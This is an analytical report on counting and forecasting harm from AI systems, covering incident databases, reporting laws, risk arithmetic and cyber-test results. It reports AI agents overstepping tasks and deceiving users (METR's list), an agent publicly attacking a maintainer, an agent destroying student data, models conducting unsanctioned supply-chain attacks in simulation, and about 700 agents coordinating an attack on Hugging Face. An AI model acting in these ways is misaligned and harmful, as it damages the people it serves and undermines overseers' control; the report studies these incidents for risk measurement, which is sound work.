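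Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database has 39 incidents against 23.4 million miles driven in California, or about 1.7 per million miles. The rate fell over that period, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.274). It is also rough, since some of the incidents happened outside California. Still, it suggests that growing use explains the incidents better than worsening cars do.

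The press-based count follows the official one very poorly. The correlation between the monthly figures is 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raises it only to 0.199. The two records moved in opposite directions after October 2023, when the operator Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian in an accident. Cruise's collisions fell to almost none in the official record, while the press-based count rose because of the coverage.

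### Lists of AI agent incidents

Since no general database records agents' behaviour in much detail, several groups have built their own lists. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 events in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intention. METR gathered them for its assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

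Eighteen of the 44 cases come from METR's own tests. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked those that seemed most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two anonymously. Nearly half the list comes from Anthropic's publications, which probably has more to do with how much Anthropic discloses than with how its models compare with others.

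The count of 44 therefore doesn't measure how often such incidents happen, but the list is a useful record of what agents have done. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and deceived somebody. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, an agent that did escape monitoring would be the least likely to appear on the list, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

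The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, searched social media instead. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for cases of AI systems secretly working against their users and for related behaviour, such as ignoring instructions. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers collected 3,391,950 posts on X that mentioned AI and some sign of trouble, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 scored these from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

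The top-scoring incident involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The collection also includes a Claude Code agent that destroyed two and a half years of student work, which is almost certainly the Grigorev case. Because such lists overlap, adding their totals would count some incidents more than once.

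The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints doesn't explain the rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept, though, that people may have been using agents more, or paying more attention to good evidence of misbehaviour. The total also depends heavily on the cut-off score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum score of 6 would have left 182.

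Later figures suggest the rise was not steady. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project funded by AISI, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since January. If the observatory counts incidents the same way the study did, the monthly number roughly halved between March and June and then recovered. Agents' tendency to misbehave probably doesn't change that quickly, so changes in use and attention may explain much of the variation.

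Kumar and colleagues searched more widely for their registry, drawing on 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. Of these, 184 (38%) involved real harm, but this percentage isn't the chance that an agent failure does harm. The registry includes 285 records of researchers reporting a weakness or demonstrating an attack, and only five of those involved real harm. If researchers had published fewer demonstrations, the percentage would have been higher for the same amount of harm.

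### What companies must report

Companies know about far more incidents than journalists do, so legal duties to report them could fill some of the gaps in incident counts. Three laws impose such duties specifically on AI companies. They set different deadlines and recipients for the reports, but all three focus on severe events.

| Law | Who reports | What | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
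| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (for example in critical infrastructure) | Companies that supply or use them | Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Their developers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harm, harmful theft of a model, harmful loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
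| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of leading developers | Much the same kinds of event | Within 72 hours | The state |

Most of these duties begin only after harm occurs. Gomez and colleagues note, for instance, that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer would know about the theft at once but might never learn what the thieves did with the model. Of the triggers Gomez and colleagues examined in the two laws, only SB 53's clause on deceptive models applies without confirmed harm. By contrast, international health rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

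The thresholds are also high. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53 treats harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The Arup theft was about a fortieth of that sum. Even if the law covered this kind of fraud, forty such thefts wouldn't reach the threshold, because the law doesn't add separate incidents together. By contrast, the EU's rules on computer failures at banks and other financial firms require firms to combine incidents with the same root cause, and one of their thresholds is a loss of €100,000.

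Lower reporting thresholds may lead an authority to miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones. For harms that occur constantly at a low level, Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies report abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write down, before releasing a model, their case that it doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, whether or not it did harm, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. Ortega took the idea from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also cover near misses. But he limits the proposal to models that are already public, and about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that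 wasn't public.

METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access these researchers would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. Wijk and colleagues had only some of this access at OpenAI.

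None of the three laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, and no EU body is responsible for combining reports sent to national authorities with those sent to the AI Office. Regulators may therefore learn a good deal from the reports without the public totals becoming more reliable.

### Data for a true rate

Calculating a rate requires a complete count of harmful events and a measure of exposure for the same period. California's records on self-driving cars include both, with exposure measured in miles driven. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to miles would be the number of tasks in which an agent could change a live system. The count would include every such task that ended in unauthorised or destructive actions, even if a safeguard blocked them, and would record the date and severity of each.

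Different organisations hold these data. A developer can count the tasks its model performs, but it usually can't see the consequences. PocketOS and Railway knew that PocketOS's database was gone, while Anthropic would have seen at most a request to delete a volume. If the developer, the toolmaker and the customer all used the same incident number, an investigator could match their records.

Developers could also estimate the percentage of tasks that do harm by checking a random sample, which doesn't rely on anyone coming forward. OpenAI's figure for conversations about suicide is a percentage of this kind. Rare harms need very large samples. When a check of *n* random tasks finds no harm, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one task in 100,000 does harm, a company would have to examine about 300,000 tasks and find no harm in any of them. It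 would need AI to do most of the reading, and people would have to check how often the AI was wrong.

Misuse is harder to measure because attackers don't announce their attempts and victims often don't notice the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per attempt, but had to label both unclassifiable. Regular surveys of randomly chosen companies would help if they asked about failed attempts and the money lost, as well as whether an attack had occurred.

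For military targeting, the useful figures would be how many targets commanders approved with AI support and how many of those later proved wrong. Only governments hold these figures. An auditor with security clearance could publish the ratio without revealing any individual operation.

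## Why harm could become more frequent and more severe

Nobody knows the true rate of AI incidents, so nobody can calculate next year's harm. But there is some evidence about which way the things it depends on are moving. Expected yearly harm is the product of three factors:

expected yearly harm = exposure × incident rate × average severity

Exposure is how much people use AI, counted in users, tasks, actions or hours. The incident rate is the share of that use that ends in harm. Severity is how much harm one incident does, in lives, money or lost service. Suppose companies give agents 10 million tasks a year, one in 100,000 ends in harm, and the average loss is $50,000. The expected harm is 100 incidents and $5 million in losses a year.

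The factors multiply, so doubling all three makes the harm eight times as large. A rise in one factor can also mask a fall in another, as happened with the chatbot conversations about suicide.

An estimate of how often harm occurs has to use the same unit of exposure throughout. When agents take on longer tasks, the rate of harm per task goes up. Measuring exposure in actions would record the same change as more exposure, and counting it in both places would exaggerate the effect.

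### Exposure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that at least 700 million people used the leading AI systems every week. The expected harm depends on how people use them. Asking a chatbot for a recipe adds almost nothing, while giving an agent access to a company's servers adds much more. Nobody publishes the number of actions agents take on live systems, which would be the most useful figure for judging this risk.

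OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its cyber-defence service, Daybreak, over six months. The offer covers water utilities, electricity grid operators, local government and community banks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Many of these organisations have no security budget and would otherwise have adopted AI slowly. The subsidy should improve their defences, but it also puts one supplier's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking.

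Governments are also giving AI a larger role. British ministers want frontier models to search government systems for weaknesses, and the Pentagon gave its Maven AI system long-term status in the same month that Maven was supporting strikes in Iran. The electricity sector is further behind. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes AI's transformation of grid operations as increasingly likely, which suggests that most of it has yet to happen.

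For misuse, exposure means the number of attempts. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, similar to incidents CISA has reported in the United States. On 27 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, announced disruption to its online services. Three days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack behind the disruption. The government has not identified the tools, so this is an early assessment. Benefit payments continued, but some services were still offline about a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

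### Errors over long tasks

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful error each time it acts. The chance of getting through 1,000 actions without one is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one harmful error is about 63%.

| Actions in the task | At 0.1% per action | At 0.01% per action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
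| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

If an agent makes a tenth as many errors per action but takes ten times as many actions per task, each task is no safer. This calculation oversimplifies by assuming that every action is equally risky and that errors are independent. Agents sometimes catch their own mistakes. Errors also cluster, as they did when OpenAI gave its agents impossible hacking tasks. For the same average number of errors per task, clustering means that fewer tasks go wrong but those that do contain many errors.

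In December 2025, Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the length of some cyber tasks AI can complete by itself was doubling about every eight months. By April 2026 the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) estimate of the doubling time was four months, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. Computer Weekly applies the figure to AI capabilities in general, but AISI describes its trend as coming from a narrow set of cyber tests.

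Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and eightfold if it doubles every four months. If the number of actions per task grew at the same rate, then with the faster doubling the error rate per action would have to fall to an eighth of its previous level each year to keep the risk per task constant.

The evidence on whether error rates are falling that fast is mixed. OpenAI's own assessments show a steep improvement in how its chatbots respond to people who talk about suicide. Of Anthropic's models in the badly isolated tests, only the newest stopped by itself. But in September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. These attacks reach victims through software they trust and install.

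In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), a second AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, played the part of the computers and people that the tested agent dealt with. Most simulations began with a summary of supposed earlier work, so the agent started in the middle of a long hacking job. The second model could also rewind a simulation and try another approach, so the researchers were looking for bad behaviour rather than sampling ordinary use. They had also switched off the safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of what they saw. For these reasons, the frequency of bad behaviour in the tests is no guide to its frequency in commercial products. The comparison between models is more informative, and it is evidence against the idea that more capable models will automatically behave better.

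### The December 2026 network test

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI stresses that the network has strong security controls and that nobody deliberately planted a way in. The models started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no login. They had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator account that controls the research division's Windows systems.

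| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even so, this is a large change since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier, weakly defended network, which AISI reported it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. Although AISI knew the models well, it underestimated how quickly they would improve.

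Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. One of Windows' defences for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer defences. AISI called this an unintended position of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

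The test was also harder than a real attack in some ways, because the simulated company had no forgotten old servers and no employees to deceive. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said its network may be more secure than those of many real companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Help Net Security adds that a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results.

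Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He doesn't take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into well-defended organisations or evade a capable security team. That seems a fair reading. If an attacker paid $168 per attempt and only one in 50 attempts on real networks succeeded, each successful break-in would cost about $8,400.

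OpenAI's safeguards and account bans keep most attackers from getting that price, but they won't apply to models that anyone can download. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to the Astra models during 2027. They could take longer, since AISI cautioned that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

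Irregular, the company that supplied Anthropic's faulty test environments, also tests models against real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

### Permissions and shared suppliers

The damage an error causes depends largely on what the agent can access. The PocketOS agent would have done no harm with a token that could only change web addresses. Companies are tempted to grant wider access because it lets an agent finish more work and ask fewer questions. Errors can therefore become more harmful even if the model stays the same.

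Shared suppliers also raise severity by connecting failures across firms. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year, an average of 10 will have one each year, whether or not the failures are connected. But when they are connected, many of them are more likely to happen in the same year.

| | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
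| Average failures a year | 10 | About 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with none | About 1 in 23,000 | 0.7% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 100 fail at once | Practically zero | 0.5% | 1% |

If the firms fail independently, between 4 and 17 of them fail in nearly every year, and the chance of more than 100 failing in a year is less than one in 10⁶⁰. If all the firms depend on a single component, no firm fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail together in the other year. In the middle column, each firm has a 0.5% risk of its own and a 0.5% risk from the shared component.

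The average is the same in all three columns, but 1,000 simultaneous failures do more than 100 times the harm of 10. When one bank is down, people can use another while specialists help it recover, but if every bank is down, people have no alternative and there aren't enough specialists, as the slow recovery from the CrowdStrike failure showed.

AI systems are unusually prone to linked failures. Thousands of companies may use copies of one model, and a hidden instruction that misleads one copy will probably mislead many others. Irregular's mistake in setting up its tests exposed outsiders to models from both Anthropic and Meta.

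A shared supplier is still often the safer choice for each customer. If a good supplier cut the annual risk of failure for each of 1,000 firms from 1% to 0.5%, the average number of failures would fall from ten a year to five, and any firm would be sensible to sign up. But the government would face a 0.5% chance each year of all 1,000 failing at once. No single firm has a reason to account for that risk, so the market won't correct it by itself.

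### Rare events and the total

The average severity of past incidents can be badly misleading if a few very large events cause most of the damage. Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, have followed this pattern. *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates that two worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had meant to confine the damage to Ukraine. GovAI thinks worst-case versions of either worm, with modest changes to the code, could have done about $100 billion of damage.

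A made-up year of AI incidents shows what this does to the total:

| Event (illustrative) | Expected number a year | Loss each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small accident | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Theft about the size of Arup's | 10 | $25 million | $250 million |
| Catastrophic attack | 0.01 | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The catastrophic attack happens once a century on average but accounts for about three-quarters of expected harm. Recorded losses in the other 99 years are about $350 million, and an estimate based on those records alone would be about a quarter of the real expected loss.

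The conclusion depends heavily on the 1% yearly chance of an attack. If the chance were one in 10,000, the attack would add only $10 million, less than 3% of the total. We can't tell from experience which figure is right, because even with a 1% yearly chance, ten years without an attack would be 90% likely. Estimating the chance therefore requires working out how such an attack would happen and what might stop it.

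GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines what it would take to cause $100 billion of damage through the American electricity grid. It estimates that this would require a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people, roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. Attackers could physically wreck critical equipment, or set off a spreading blackout and keep it going. Neither route was held back by just one technical obstacle that a clever model could remove. The main difficulty was organisational, since the attackers would have to combine very different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

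GovAI therefore considers the scenario a poor trigger for expensive precautions aimed specifically at preventing it. An AI good enough to let unskilled people do this would probably be more dangerous in other ways. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but fear of retaliation restrains them. GovAI considers a $10 billion attack easier to carry out and more useful as a warning level. That is still more than ten times the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

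### What experts expect

In an Australian study, 64 experts in AI and governance rated five threats using the method of Britain's National Risk Assessment. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), by members of the study team, gives the main results. The experts estimated a 40 to 50% chance that AI would cause at least "moderate" harm within five years by giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as advanced cyberattacks or biological weapons. Moderate harm starts at more than nine deaths or $20 million in damage. If such harm occurred, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion of damage a year in Australia.

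They estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI companies losing control of a model would cause such harm. British risk assessors normally call that range "highly unlikely", while the Strategist article calls it "far from a remote chance". Both descriptions fit, so it is better to quote the number. The top of the severity range is ten times the bottom, so multiplying likelihood by severity gives a very uncertain result.

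In a larger study from late 2025, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds about 24 risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts gave many of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no additional precautions. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider such risks intolerable.

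MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. The experts' 10% therefore covers all of these outcomes, not only a million deaths. The experts also had to rely on judgement, whereas engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident from tests of parts and decades of operation. MIT Sloan warns against adding the 24 figures together, because the risks overlap.

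Forecasters questioned in May and June 2026 thought a major harm event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The group included "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, as well as AI experts, so the result is harder to attribute to the worries of people who work on AI risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no overall probability. According to the report, agents make it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm, and it was still uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. The report was published in February, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the Zero Energy results.

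The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. The forecast covers whether such an attack will happen, not how severe it will be, so a small one would fulfil it.

### AI-aided defence

Defenders can use the same models. AISI's engineers had frontier models search AISI's research platform for flaws, and one model found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI says the search that found it cost under £150 and that a routine review would probably have missed the problem. In British government hackathons, staff used AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which the government then repaired, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces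 Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* puts the total from two pilot schemes at over 1,000.

Defenders have an advantage because they can examine their own software before anyone else sees it, but they must also repair the flaws they find. The British government has cut its average repair time from 50 days to eight, which ministers credit to a central monitoring service rather than to AI. Haigh now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, but hurried repairs can also do damage, as they did in the November outages.

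Developers have also made their models harder to abuse. AISI's testers look for a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing a model's safety rules. DSIT reports that the time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still got past the safety rules of every system tested, and a determined attacker can spend several hours finding a method that then works on any request.

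### AI as normal technology

The best-known case against alarm is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to bring great changes, but over decades.

One argument for expecting harm to grow slowly is that organisations take time to put a model's abilities to use. Someone has to turn the model into a product, and then companies have to reorganise their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since regulators and managers demand evidence before a system is used. On this view, exposure to AI failures grows more slowly than test scores suggest, and people have time to learn from small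 failures before large ones become possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to control accidents for ordinary commercial reasons. In self-driving cars, Waymo had the better safety record and expanded, while Cruise lost its permit after the accident with the pedestrian and later shut down its taxi business. Tools such as narrow permissions, monitoring, fail-safes and audits already exist, and they work even if the model behaves badly. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences outside the model, such as email filters, which can check where a message came from and where its links lead.

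Much of the evidence supports them. An ordinary strong password stopped the intruder at Monterrey, and an access token with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would have saved PocketOS's data. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports, from the NCSC's annual review, that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. In the year to August 2026 the agency helped with 337 attacks and rated 80 of them nationally significant, down from 429 and 204 the year before. The agency may have changed how it sorts cases, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a surge in serious attacks before September. The reported rise in AI-assisted attacks came just after that period.

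Other evidence goes against them. Slow adoption protects organisations that have regulators, budgets and cautious managers. Criminals have none of these, and the attack frameworks are free. Adoption wasn't slow in the war with Iran either, where officers used Maven for more than 1,000 targets in a day. Commercial discipline works only if customers see the failures. A robot taxi's crash is visible, but two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into didn't know about the break-ins, and OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to realise that its own agents had carried it out.

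The weakest assumption is probably that organisations will use safeguards just because they exist. Security staff have asked for better passwords and fewer exposed systems for decades. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, has said that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap", Eastern Eye reports. Organisations could get away with this neglect while there were too few attackers to probe every system. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile operations faster, larger and more efficient without changing their goals, and that alone would make the same neglect more harmful.

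GovAI's grid study also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it found that organising an attack was harder than any technical step in it. But AI agents have begun to coordinate. At Hugging Face, about 700 of them shared credentials, divided up the work and recruited one another with no person in charge. They were attacking one company's ordinary servers, which is far easier than keeping a national grid down for a week. If agents learn to coordinate as well against many well-defended targets at once, the difficulty of organising an attack would protect the grid much less than it does now.
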